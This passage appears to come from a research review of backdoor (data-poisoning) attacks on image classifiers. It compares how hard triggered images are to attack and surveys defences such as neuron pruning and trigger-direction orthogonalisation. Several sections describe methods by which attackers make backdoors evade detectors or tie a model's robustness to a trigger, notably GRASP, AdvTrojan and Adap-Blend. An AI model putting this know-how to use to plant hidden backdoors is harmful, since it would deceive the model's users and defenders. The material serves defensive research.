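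There is some evidence that patches act through a few strongly activated neurons. Wang, Xiang and colleagues capped each neuron's activation in three early layers at a low level that still preserved accuracy on clean images. This cut the ASR from 99.8% to 1.5% for a patch trigger on CIFAR-100, but only from 99.8% to 78.2% for the chessboard on GTSRB. They suggest that the chessboard works by changing many neurons slightly, which a cap doesn't prevent. A sudden collapse therefore seems more likely for patches than for faint triggers that cover the whole image, though the capping experiment did not involve an adversarial attack.

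Contrast alone doesn't explain the differences between backdoors. BadNets uses a patch that PGD can barely alter, yet it had one of the smaller gaps in step counts. WaNet, which warps the image subtly, had one of the larger gaps.

### A larger region for the target class

Poisoning may also move the boundary of the target class outwards, so an image must move further to leave the class. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how few poisoned images this takes. It represents each class by a prototype, the average of the class's features near the network's output, and studies the thin strip halfway between two prototypes. Few training images fall in this strip, so little data determines where the boundary lies.

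In their main result, an attacker relabels k images from this strip as the target class. If this changes the network's weights only slightly, the share of the strip not classified as the target shrinks exponentially with k, while accuracy on clean images hardly changes. In their experiments, five to ten poisoned images were enough for the network to assign the target label to more than 95% of the strip.

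They then designed a trigger that moves images into such a strip between classes. By poisoning five images (0.01% of CIFAR-10), they created a backdoor in a ResNet-18 that worked on over 99% of triggered test images.

This shows that a backdoor can enlarge the target region very easily, but not that a triggered image lies deep inside it. The strip is thin and has other classes on both sides, so an image there could be close to a boundary even after the strip becomes part of the target region. Feng and colleagues measured ASR and accuracy but did not count attack steps. Their trigger is also designed to exploit the strip, while a white square or a Hello Kitty cartoon may move images somewhere else.

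An enlarged region should also affect images without a trigger. Compared with a clean model, clean airplane images might need more steps to leave the "airplane" class, and attacks on clean frog images might end in "airplane" more often. If only triggered images changed, the cause would have to be more specific to the trigger than a general expansion of the target class.

### Why the original class often returns

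The trigger changes the model's answer but leaves most of the frog visible. The frog's features may still raise the "frog" logit, while the trigger raises the "airplane" logit much further. "Frog" would then have the second-highest logit before the attack begins.

With cross-entropy loss, PGD pushes an image mainly towards the runner-up class, because each competing class's gradient is weighted by its probability. If the logits are 9 for airplane, 4 for frog and 1 for ship, "frog" has about 20 times the weight of "ship". The image may be classified as "frog" while the neurons that respond to the trigger are still fully active. So if the runner-up is the original class, the attack can return to it without escaping those neurons, though Yin and colleagues speculate that it has escaped them.

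This is compatible with the overfitting that pushes down all the other classes' logits. If the trigger lowers those logits by similar amounts, "frog" stays ahead of "ship". If it lowers "frog" more, or if the slope towards "ship" is much steeper, the image may end up classified as "ship", which could explain some of the triggered images that do not return.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

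Several of these explanations could be true of the same image. For example, a trigger that the network learns early might produce both a large margin and a flat slope. The table gives a measurement for each explanation. The trigger direction used there is the average difference between one layer's activations on triggered images and its activations on the same images without the trigger.

| Explanation | Expected result if it is correct | Measurement |
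|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | The gap in step counts disappears between images with equal margins | Logit margin of every image before the attack |
| Flatter slope | Triggered images have a smaller s at the same margin | L1 norm of the margin's gradient at every step |
| Internal feature | The margin falls slowly, then suddenly as the response to the trigger collapses | Margin and activation along the trigger direction after every step |
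| Rounding in the loss | The gap shrinks when the attack uses logits directly | Step counts with cross-entropy and with the Carlini–Wagner loss |
| Early fitting | The gap is larger for triggers that the network learned sooner | Loss on poisoned images in each epoch, compared with later step counts |
| Trigger too strong to erase | Fainter versions of the same trigger need fewer steps at an equal ASR | Step counts for one pattern at several contrasts |
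| Enlarged target region | Clean images of the target class also need more steps | Step counts for each class in the backdoored model and a clean one |
| Original object still visible | Most images that return had their original class as the runner-up | Order of the logits before the attack |

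## Backdoors whose triggered inputs are not harder to attack

Yin and colleagues planted all six of their backdoors with standard methods. With at least one common backdoor, triggered inputs did not take extra steps to attack, and attackers may be able to avoid the extra steps in other backdoors with little effort. The extra steps therefore don't come simply from having a backdoor, because then they should occur with every working backdoor, however the attacker built it.

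### A trigger that works only when it is nearly exact

In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues asked why trigger inversion works so well for defenders. In this method, a defender who doesn't know the trigger uses gradient descent to look for a small pattern that makes the model put many clean images in one class. Zhu and colleagues attribute its success to a low change rate, meaning that the model's output changes slowly around triggered images. Many rough copies of the trigger therefore also work, and the search only has to find one.

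They never express the change rate itself as a number. In their experiments, they measure the trigger effective radius, the smallest change to the trigger's own pixels that alters the prediction, averaged over many triggered images. A low change rate corresponds to a large radius. In their theory, they use the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change among points near an image.

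Across ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, those with a larger radius tended to be easier to detect with Neural Cleanse, a standard inversion method (r² = 0.60). On BadNets models, the trigger's radius was always much larger than the corresponding radius for the ordinary task. This is consistent with the extra PGD steps that Yin and colleagues found, but radius and step count measure different things. For a patch trigger, the radius covers only changes to the patch, while PGD can change the whole image.

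Zhu and colleagues then raised the change rate with a method called GRASP, which needs access only to the training data. With their usual settings on CIFAR-10, the attacker stamps the trigger, such as a white square, on 3,000 images and gives them the target label, such as "airplane", as in BadNets. The attacker also stamps the trigger on another 300 images, adds random noise to its pixels, and keeps the true labels, so a frog with a noisy square is still labeled "frog".

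A rough calculation shows why this makes the output steeper. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a 3-by-3 white square raises 27 colour values by 0.5 each, the triggered frog lies 0.5 × √27 ≈ 2.6 from the plain frog. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 puts the speckled square about 0.1 × √27 ≈ 0.52 from the clean one. The output has to change from "airplane" to "frog" in a fifth of the distance, so for the same change in output the average slope must be five times as steep.

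Zhu and colleagues prove that if the noise is smaller than the distance between the plain and triggered images, GRASP gives the model a larger local Lipschitz constant. They write in the abstract that GRASP reduces the change rate, but in both their method and their theorem it increases. The proof assumes that the decision boundary lies halfway between training points with different labels, and a real network's boundary may lie elsewhere.

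GRASP made the backdoors much harder to detect while their ASR stayed above 95% in nearly all the models. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a backdoored model above a clean one, so 50% is guessing. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, GRASP cut the AUC of Neural Cleanse from 79.9% to 54.7%. The AUC of Pixel, another inversion method, fell less, from 91.8% to 80.2%. GRASP also made repair less effective. Retraining a BadNets model to ignore the trigger reconstructed by the inversion method TABOR lowered the real trigger's ASR by 97.5 percentage points without GRASP, but by only 1.5 points with it.

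Trigger inversion starts from clean images and searches for the trigger, whereas the attacks that Yin and colleagues ran start from triggered images and try to leave the region where the backdoor works. A small, steep region is hard to find from outside but should be easy to leave. By the step-count formula, a steeper margin means fewer steps, so GRASP should shrink the gap in attack difficulty between triggered and clean images. Zhu and colleagues did not run an attack from triggered images.

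If a GRASP trigger is too delicate, a defender can disable it by adding a little noise to every input without disturbing ordinary predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the trigger's radius above that of the ordinary task. Images with a trigger built this way might still be somewhat harder to attack than clean images.

WaNet and Input-Aware complicate this further, because both already use similar training. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), WaNet's training puts triggers on an extra 20% of images and Input-Aware's on an extra 10%, while keeping the true labels. Presumably these triggers are altered, since otherwise the labels would contradict each other. Yet Yin and colleagues found some of their largest gaps in step counts for these two backdoors. Teaching a network to reject near-copies of a trigger may therefore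 not be enough to make triggered images easy to attack.

### Patches resist a small attack and faint triggers often do not

In a more direct test, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts backdoors into two categories. Category A backdoors, such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Input-Aware, are easy to identify, and according to the paper, the network learns them so thoroughly that it is hard for an attack to move the prediction away from the target class. Category B backdoors, such as Blended, SSBA and WaNet, are more fragile because their triggers are entangled with the image's ordinary features.

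They trained networks on poisoned data and attacked every training image with iFGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the budget was 2/255 and the attack took five steps of 2/255 each, so the first step could use the whole budget. They then split the images into those whose loss stayed low, meaning the attack had mostly failed, and those whose loss became high.

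They report the size of the high-loss group and the share of it that was poisoned. From these figures and their 10% poisoning rate, one can work out how many triggered and clean images resisted the attack:

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: triggered | CIFAR-10: clean | GTSRB: triggered | GTSRB: clean | Tiny ImageNet: triggered | Tiny ImageNet: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.9% | 9% | 100% | 38% | 99.9% | 23% |
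| TrojanNN | 99.5% | 15% | 99.8% | 47% | 99.6% | 22% |
| Input-Aware | 97.4% | 8% | 99.6% | 48% | 98.5% | 19% |
| Blended | 10% | 10% | 51% | 24% | 83% | 22% |
| SSBA | 6% | 10% | 77% | 5% | 38% | 26% |
| WaNet | 0.6% | 15% | 0.5% | 41% | 50% | 21% |

Triggered images are not always harder to attack, and WaNet is the clearest counterexample. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, its triggered images almost never resisted attack, while a fair share of clean images did. Blended and SSBA images on CIFAR-10 were about as vulnerable as clean images. The cut-off for Blended and SSBA may have been a default, since the split removed exactly 10% of the data, as it did on a dataset with no poison. Still, triggered images were no more common among the removed images than in the whole dataset.

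The categories don't always apply on the other datasets. SSBA is in the fragile category, but on GTSRB 77% of its triggered images resisted the attack, compared with 5% of clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes, triggered images were more resistant than clean ones under all six backdoors. Zhao and Wressnegger used a smaller budget there, 1/255, and replaced the Hello Kitty cartoon with random noise as the Blended trigger. So fragility depends on the dataset as well as the trigger, and perhaps also on the size of the attack.

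A different test separated the categories much more consistently. Zhao and Wressnegger trained networks on the poisoned data with PGD-based adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. On all three datasets, BadNets, TrojanNN and Input-Aware kept an ASR of at least 99%. Blended, SSBA and WaNet ended with an ASR between 2% and 14%.

An argument in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) may explain part of this. If the attack's budget is large enough to erase a trigger, the triggered image can't be robust within that budget, because subtracting the trigger restores the original class. During adversarial training at 8/255, the perturbations would not erase a patch, but they could cancel much of a faint trigger, so the network would have trouble learning to rely on it.

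The same argument doesn't explain why attacks succeeded on Blended images at 2/255. At the blend ratio of 0.1 that Zhao and Wressnegger used, the cartoon trigger can shift a colour value by as much as 25 levels. An attack limited to two levels can't remove a shift that large, so it must have overcome the trigger's effect while leaving most of the trigger in the image.

### Conflicting results for Blended and WaNet

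Three groups disagree about whether images with Blended triggers are harder to attack than clean ones. Yin and colleagues found that they take more steps to attack, although the gap was among the smaller ones they measured. Zhao and Wressnegger found no difference on CIFAR-10. Pu, Song and Wang, whose measurements with random noise appeared earlier, claim that faint Blended triggers are easy to destroy and leave an image less robust than a clean one. They claim that BadNets images, by contrast, can lie very far from the decision boundary because the model is so confident about them.

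The different kinds of perturbation used make the conflict harder to explain. Suppose a faint cartoon shifts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, changing the pattern's overall strength by only around 2%, whereas PGD could remove the pattern completely. A faint trigger spread over the whole image should therefore survive random noise better than it survives PGD. Yet PGD needed extra steps on Blended images, and the claim of fragility comes from the group that used random noise.

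The size of the noise matters for BadNets, but it can't support the claim that Blended is the more delicate of the two. With very strong noise, Pu, Song and Wang detected poisoned images almost perfectly for both attacks. They also did not check how often the predicted class changed, so their claim about Blended is best treated as a guess.

The conflict between the results of Yin and colleagues and those of Zhao and Wressnegger is more serious, because both groups used gradient attacks on a ResNet-18 with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Their results differ most for WaNet. In one experiment, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of the triggered images by changing each colour value by at most two levels. In the other, some images took more than 20 steps of one level each. Different step sizes are unlikely to explain this difference, because if a boundary lies within two levels of an image, an attack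 that moves one level at a time should normally cross it within a few steps.

The networks probably differed too. Yin and colleagues trained without augmentation, and their clean accuracy stayed below 90%. When Zhao and Wressnegger retrained networks normally on the images left after their split, accuracy was above 93%, which suggests that they did use augmentation. A network trained without shifted or flipped copies of a warped image can fit that image very tightly, which might give it the large margin that a high step count requires. If so, the extra steps for WaNet come partly from a training choice that few people would make in practice. Training the same backdoor with and without augmentation and running the same attack on both models would test this.

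BadNets triggers do not make inputs harder to attack. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, BadNets images changed class within 12 steps, which would allow changes of up to 12/255 at 1/255 per step. Zhao and Wressnegger report that patch-type triggers resist attacks with budgets up to 8/255. The two results are consistent if Yin and colleagues set a budget larger than 8/255, or none.

### Rotations, contrast and compression

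Resistance to PGD doesn't reliably predict resistance to ordinary changes in an image. Zhao and Wressnegger repeated their split on CIFAR-10, replacing the adversarial attack with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits such as rotations and colour changes. By the same calculation, 38% of WaNet's triggered images ended up with a high loss, compared with 17% of clean images. The figures for triggered and clean images were 11% and 19% for BadNets, and 0.3% and 24% for Input-Aware. The differences for Blended and SSBA were small.

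WaNet is again the fragile backdoor, perhaps because rotating or shearing an image interferes with its warp. The attack had separated almost all BadNets images from most clean ones, but the edits were much worse at this because they left the model's predictions unchanged for the large majority of both groups.

*Gradient Shaping* shows that a patch trigger can withstand one kind of image change and fail under another. Zhu and colleagues used BadNets to backdoor a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, then corrupted the triggered test images at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the ASR was 74.6% after a change in brightness, 39.2% after JPEG compression and 6.9% after a reduction in contrast. A strong reduction in contrast moves a white square far more than eight intensity levels towards the grey of its surroundings.

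The steeper GRASP trigger did about as well, with an ASR at the highest severity of 69.2% for brightness, 42.5% for JPEG and 13.6% for contrast. It fails when speckled because the network learned to reject GRASP's noise, which changes each pixel of the square separately. The network did not learn to reject changes in brightness and contrast, which move the pixels together. The change rate in one direction is therefore a poor guide to the rate in others.

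### A trigger that removes the model's defences

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes AdvTrojan, a backdoor whose trigger is designed to make images easier to attack. Without the trigger, the model behaves like an adversarially trained one. With the trigger, it still classifies the image correctly but becomes as vulnerable as an ordinary network. For the attack to work, the attacker must add the trigger and then a small adversarial perturbation.

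To train it, the attacker first prepares an ordinary, vulnerable classifier. The new model then learns from four sorts of image:

- clean images with their true labels
- adversarially perturbed images with their true labels
- triggered images with the ordinary classifier's predictions
- triggered images that also carry a perturbation computed against the ordinary classifier, with that classifier's predictions, which are mostly wrong

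The last group teaches the model to make the ordinary classifier's mistakes, but only when the trigger is there.

On CIFAR-10, the finished model classified 89.3% of clean images correctly. Under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 39.8% on images without a working trigger and 0.27% on images with one. As a control, Liu and colleagues put the same pattern in a random position on the images without a working trigger. The pattern therefore weakened the model only when it was in the position the model had learned.

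Liu and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps, which few studies do. They tried 1, 5, 10 and up to 1,000 steps with the total budget held fixed. With the trigger, accuracy was close to zero at every setting above one step, whereas without it, accuracy levelled off well above zero, even after hundreds of extra steps.

They describe the trigger as moving the image close to the decision boundary, and elsewhere as changing which features the model uses, which brings the boundary closer to the image. The second description fits their measurements better. As they made the trigger brighter on CIFAR-10, the model's internal features changed little until the trigger reached about 80% of full strength, then changed sharply, while the predicted class stayed the same.

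The attacker chooses the target class when making the perturbation, not during training. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the chosen class in 52 to 87% of cases, depending on the class. The trigger therefore makes wrong answers in general easier to cause. Targeting was much less reliable on MNIST, where it succeeded in under 10% of cases when the chosen class was "0".

AdvTrojan is a weaker counterexample than it may seem. A BadNets image starts in the target class, and the attack has to move it to another class, whereas an AdvTrojan image starts in its correct class. AdvTrojan is therefore not quite a backdoor by the usual definition, in which the trigger alone produces a wrong answer. Part of the difference between triggered and clean images also arises because adversarial training has made the clean images unusually hard to attack. AdvTrojan still shows that an attacker can tie a model's robustness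 to a trigger and choose whether the trigger raises or lowers it.

### What a filter based on resistance misses

Zhao and Wressnegger tested a defense that discards the images that resist attack and then retrains normally. On CIFAR-10 this worked against BadNets and TrojanNN, leaving an ASR of 4.5% for BadNets and 1.6% for TrojanNN. It failed against Blended, SSBA and WaNet, where the ASR was at least 98.6%, because nearly all the poisoned images had stayed in the training set.

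The result for Input-Aware is more worrying. The filter caught over 97% of its 5,000 poisoned images, but the roughly 130 it missed were enough to give the retrained model an ASR of 99.9%. To counter the poisoned images that the filter misses, Zhao and Wressnegger add adversarial training at the end. This reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%, but clean accuracy was about 83%, roughly ten points lower than with normal training.

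The defence by Yin and colleagues ranks images by step count and gradient, and GRASP could undermine both measures. A steeper margin lowers the step count and tends to raise the gradient, unless the model is so confident that the loss gradient vanishes. Both changes lower an image's score. The attacker would need only a few hundred extra images and no control over training. Until someone tests this, a low step count is weak evidence that an image is clean.

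GRASP allows a cleaner test of how backdoors work than comparing different triggers does. One could train two models with the same white square and the same ASR, one with the speckled copies and one without, and attack triggered images on both. If the GRASP model needed far fewer steps while its neurons responded to the square just as strongly, the step count would reflect how steeply the output changes around the trigger, not how strongly the network represents the trigger internally.

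## How a trigger is represented inside the network

Comparing how strongly two models represent the same trigger requires knowing what to measure. Researchers have described a trigger's internal form as a single direction in activation space, as a small set of neurons, and as an ordinary feature that happens to predict the target class. These descriptions partly overlap, and they come from different experiments, mostly on different kinds of network.

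### The residual stream and the [CLS] token

The evidence for a single direction comes mainly from vision transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues examined ViT-B-16, which divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token of 768 activations. The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately.

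The attention layer and the MLP each compute an update and add it to the token's existing numbers, so a token that enters a block as x leaves it as x + a + m, where a is the attention layer's update and m is the MLP's. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. One layer can therefore pass information to a later one by adding a vector in some direction, which the later layer can read by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction.

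One extra token, [CLS], doesn't correspond to any patch. It collects information from the other tokens through attention, and the final layer classifies the image from this token alone. A white square in the corner can change the classification only if attention carries information about it to the [CLS] token.

### Finding the trigger direction and removing it

Karayalçin and colleagues ran pairs of images through each model, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the differences in activations at each layer:

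rˡ = (1/N) Σ (xₜˡ − xˡ)

Here xˡ stands for the activations of a clean image at layer l, xₜˡ for those of the same image with the trigger, and N for the number of pairs. Both images in a pair show the same subject, so most of its effect cancels out. One version of this trigger direction is calculated from the [CLS] token and another from all the tokens joined end to end. Both versions require knowing the trigger, so the method is useful for research but not as a practical defence.

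The activations of any two groups of images differ on average, whether or not the network uses that difference. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations along this direction changes the network's answer. In these steering tests, they added the direction to the activations of clean images at one layer and measured the share of images that switched to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured the share that returned to their original class. For each model, they reported the layer where the sum of these two shares rose most from the layer before.

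Their other test, weight orthogonalisation, changes the model permanently:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

W is any weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and r̂ is the trigger direction from the chosen layer, scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀW gives the part of the layer's output along r̂, and the subtraction removes it. In two dimensions, suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would write (5, 5). The part along r̂ has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂. This edit was applied to the patch embedding and to the output weights of every attention layer and MLP, so no layer could write along r̂ for any image.

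### Results on 33 models

They downloaded ready-made backdoored models from BackdoorBench and averaged the results over the 33 in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Orthogonalisation removed most of the backdoors at little cost to clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
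| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The edit reduced ASR to below 5% for every backdoor except Blended on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the ASR that remained. In the Blended model with 5% poisoning, the edit only reduced ASR from 99.5% to 53.9%.

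Recovered accuracy stayed well below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the image, which is plausible for a cartoon laid over the whole picture but less convincing for a patch. BadNets and TrojanNN both use patches, yet on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, recovered accuracy after the edit was 80.7% for BadNets, almost equal to clean accuracy, and only 55.7% for TrojanNN. Testing a clean transformer on the same triggered images would show how much the distortion lowers accuracy.

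Steering was less effective than orthogonalisation. Adding the direction to the [CLS] token alone sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it returned only 21.3% of triggered images to their original class. Steering all tokens raised these figures to 93.7% and 53.8%. Subtraction from [CLS] may work poorly because the patches still carry information about the trigger, which attention can copy back into [CLS] at the next layer. Karayalçin and colleagues also did not tune the steering, and its results often depend heavily on settings such as strength.

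The all-token results are weaker evidence for a single direction than they appear to be. The joined vector can hold a different set of 768 numbers for each position in the image, so adding it can push different tokens in different directions. Orthogonalisation is a stricter test because it removes one direction from a 768-dimensional space.

### When the edit also removes the target class

Orthogonalisation can reduce ASR without removing the trigger's representation. If the edit stops the model from ever predicting the target class, ASR falls to zero even if the model still represents the trigger. Results in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened in at least one model. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning. Recall is the share of a class's images that the model assigns to that class.

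| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 91% | 70% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 92% | 81% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 73% | 38% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 75% | 14% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% | 0.0% | 90% | 0% |

The appendix gives recall without naming a class, but it is probably for the target class, the obvious one to report in a study of backdoors. The figures fit a single class with 100 test images. For WaNet, a recall of 14% and a precision of 93.3% match a model that assigned 15 images to the class and was right about 14. The figures can't be averages over all classes, because the classes in CIFAR-100 are equally large and average recall would then equal clean accuracy, whereas the edited TrojanNN model had a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a recall of zero.

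If this reading is right, the edited TrojanNN model no longer recognises any clean image of the target class. Clean accuracy barely shows this, because getting 90 of the 10,000 test images wrong lowers it by only 0.9 percentage points. The recovered accuracy of 55.7% also doesn't prove that the trigger's representation is gone. If the model can no longer predict the target class, it assigns a triggered image to the next-highest-scoring class, which may well be the image's original class.

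The likely cause is that the trigger direction overlaps with the target-class direction, which raises the target class's score with or without a trigger. Suppose there are two activations, the first measuring evidence for the target class and the second measuring the trigger, and a clean image of the target class has activations (5, 0). Removing the direction (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly trigger, leaves 4.6 units of evidence for the class. Removing (0.96, 0.28), which is mostly target class, leaves only 0.4. Some overlap is expected, because the trigger is designed to raise the target class's score, and the average difference between triggered and clean images includes that effect.

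Karayalçin and colleagues similarly suggest that in their steering tests, subtracting the direction in later layers may simply stop the model from predicting the target class.

The overlap can't explain every result. The edited BadNets and SSBA models still recognised at least 70% of clean target-class images, while their triggers almost never worked. On Tiny ImageNet at 10% poisoning, TrojanNN's recall fell only from 92% to 88%, so the loss on CIFAR-100 is not a fixed property of that backdoor. (The BadNets and WaNet models in the table are not among the 33, because their triggers worked less than 90% of the time.)

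Another experiment in the same paper gives independent evidence of overlap for some backdoors. The final layer has one list of weights per class, used to compute that class's score from the [CLS] token. Karayalçin and colleagues measured how strongly the early layers' output weights align with each list. For WaNet and BPP, the target class clearly stood out, so their early layers can affect its score almost directly. SSBA was borderline. For TrojanNN, the target class did not stand out, so any overlap between its trigger direction and the target class probably arises later in the network.

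### Patches and stealthy triggers at different depths

For triggers with a fixed pattern, such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, steering all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. The tokens there have not yet exchanged much information about the trigger, so each one responds to the part of the pattern on its own patch. These parts can look very different, as in a Hello Kitty cartoon. The joined vector can store all the separate responses because the pattern is in the same place in every image.

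WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware change each image differently, so the network's early-layer responses to them don't average into a single useful vector. For these backdoors, steering all tokens in the early layers succeeded less often than the real trigger.

Steering the [CLS] token, by contrast, had little effect in the early layers, but its success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for the stealthy triggers WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a stealthy trigger from any single patch because the trigger is spread over the whole image, while a fixed pattern requires the model to detect different things in different positions.

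The depth of the jump depended much more on the backdoor than on the dataset. For SSBA, it came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets, with similar curves at 5% and 10% poisoning. Two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, behaved similarly on Tiny ImageNet. Steering with BadNets' all-token vector worked from the first layers, but [CLS] steering worked only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering started to work a few layers in, and [CLS] steering around the middle. (Swin has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over its tokens instead.)

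The trigger direction therefore changes from layer to layer. Near the input, it corresponds to responses to pieces of the trigger. Later, it corresponds to a summary in [CLS] that the classifier can use. Measuring at only one layer can therefore miss a trigger that the network represents elsewhere.

### Backdoor neurons

Most work on backdoors in convolutional networks attributes the backdoor to particular neurons. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) found these neurons without using the trigger. They attacked the network's weights rather than the images, multiplying each neuron's weights and bias by numbers slightly above or below 1. They used PGD to choose numbers that raised the loss on clean images as much as possible.

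Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one backdoored with BadNets and the other with Input-Aware, made more mistakes than an ordinary ResNet-18 under adversarial changes of the same size. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the backdoor's target class, although the attack did not aim at any class and no image carried a trigger.

The proposed explanation is that some neurons respond to the trigger and output almost nothing on clean images. For example, if a clean image gives such a neuron a weighted input of 2 and the neuron's bias is −2.1, the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 10% and shrinking the bias by 10% makes the sum 2.2 − 1.89 = 0.31, so the neuron becomes active without the trigger.

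Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for the neurons that make the network vulnerable to changes in its weights and prunes them. It scales each neuron's weights by a number between 0 and 1, then adjusts these numbers so that the network classifies clean images correctly both with and without the worst weight changes. Neurons whose numbers end up near zero are pruned. A small set of clean images is enough to choose them because ANP adjusts one number per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with 11 million weights. With 500 images, ANP reduced the average attack success rate over six backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

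*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) found ANP less effective, with an average ASR of 49.3% after the defense on CIFAR-10, also with a ResNet-18. ANP worked against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, but ASR stayed at 100% for TrojanNN and 91% for Blended, compared with the 0.46% Wu and Wang had reported for Blended.

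An older method, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The two papers' results differ even on which backdoor it removes more easily. Wu and Wang found that it left an ASR of 5% for BadNets and 65% for Blended, while Iwahana and colleagues found 100% and 14%. Whether pruning works evidently depends on training and pruning settings as well as on how the network stores the backdoor. When pruning fails, the backdoor may be spread over many neurons, or the method may have picked the wrong ones.

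Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, used similar weight changes to detect backdoored models. They argue that disturbing ordinary neurons spreads mistakes over all classes, while disturbing backdoor neurons sends images to the target class. Because the results varied between runs, they also learned a mask over the features just before the final layer, which selects a small group that is enough for correct classification. They then disturbed the weights and classified images using only the features outside this group. This made accuracy fall much further in backdoored models, but not in clean ones.

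They also claim that BadNets leaves a less distinct trace in these late features than other backdoors do. Their evidence is that BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that relies on such traces, can fail against BadNets. This evidence is weak, because BTI-DBF may have missed a clear signal. Xu and colleagues found that its mask tended to keep every feature because nothing penalised the mask's size, and that adding a penalty overcame the problem.

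Yin and colleagues based their idea that a successful attack escapes the backdoor neurons on two sources, neither of which tests it directly. Wu and Wang changed the network's weights but not the images. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, by Mu, Niu and colleagues, reports that adversarial examples activate the same neurons as triggered images, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover attacks on images that already carry the trigger. It therefore remains unknown whether the attack suppresses these neurons' activity or only outweighs their effect on the output.

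### Between neurons and directions

Iwahana and colleagues' measure for backdoor neurons connects the description of a trigger as a set of neurons with its description as a direction. A neuron's trigger-activated change is the average change in its activation when the trigger is added to an image. The list of these changes for all the neurons in a layer is the trigger direction, and people looking for backdoor neurons pick out its largest entries.

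Defenders can't calculate these changes without the trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues looked for a substitute at the layer just before the classifier. For each class k, they computed the shortest vector s that would move every clean image in a sample into that class:

minimise ½|s|² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here x̂ᵢ is an image's features at that layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. For the target class, the entries of s closely matched the trigger-activated changes of the corresponding neurons. The target class's vector was also unusually short. In a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with BadNets, its length was 2.35 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the next shortest was 0.44 below. The target class had the shortest vector for all six backdoors tested, on all three datasets.

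So just before the classifier, the trigger shifts an image in much the same way as the most efficient shift into the target class. This is further evidence, this time from a ResNet, that the trigger direction and the target-class direction overlap near the output. The short vector doesn't show how far inside the class a triggered image lies, and neither does the enlarged target region that Feng and colleagues found.

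FeatureRE, an earlier method for reconstructing triggers, relies on a weaker kind of separation. According to Xu and colleagues, it builds on the observation that a hyperplane separates the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, the set of points a for which n · a = b. An image's position along the direction n determines which side of the boundary it is on. But triggered images can also differ from clean ones in many other directions, and a boundary that separates the two groups isn't necessarily one the network uses.

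FeatureRE also assumes that the activations representing the backdoor are orthogonal to the others. If that were always true, removing the backdoor activations wouldn't affect how well the model recognizes the target class. The recall figures for TrojanNN and WaNet suggest that it wasn't true of those two transformers.

Attackers can also make triggered and clean images harder to separate. Xu and colleagues describe Adap-Blend, in which the attacker cuts a blended trigger into 16 pieces, shows the network a random half of them during training, and uses the full trigger only afterwards. So a backdoor can work without a clear separation between the two groups, although such separation is common.

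### The trigger as an ordinary feature

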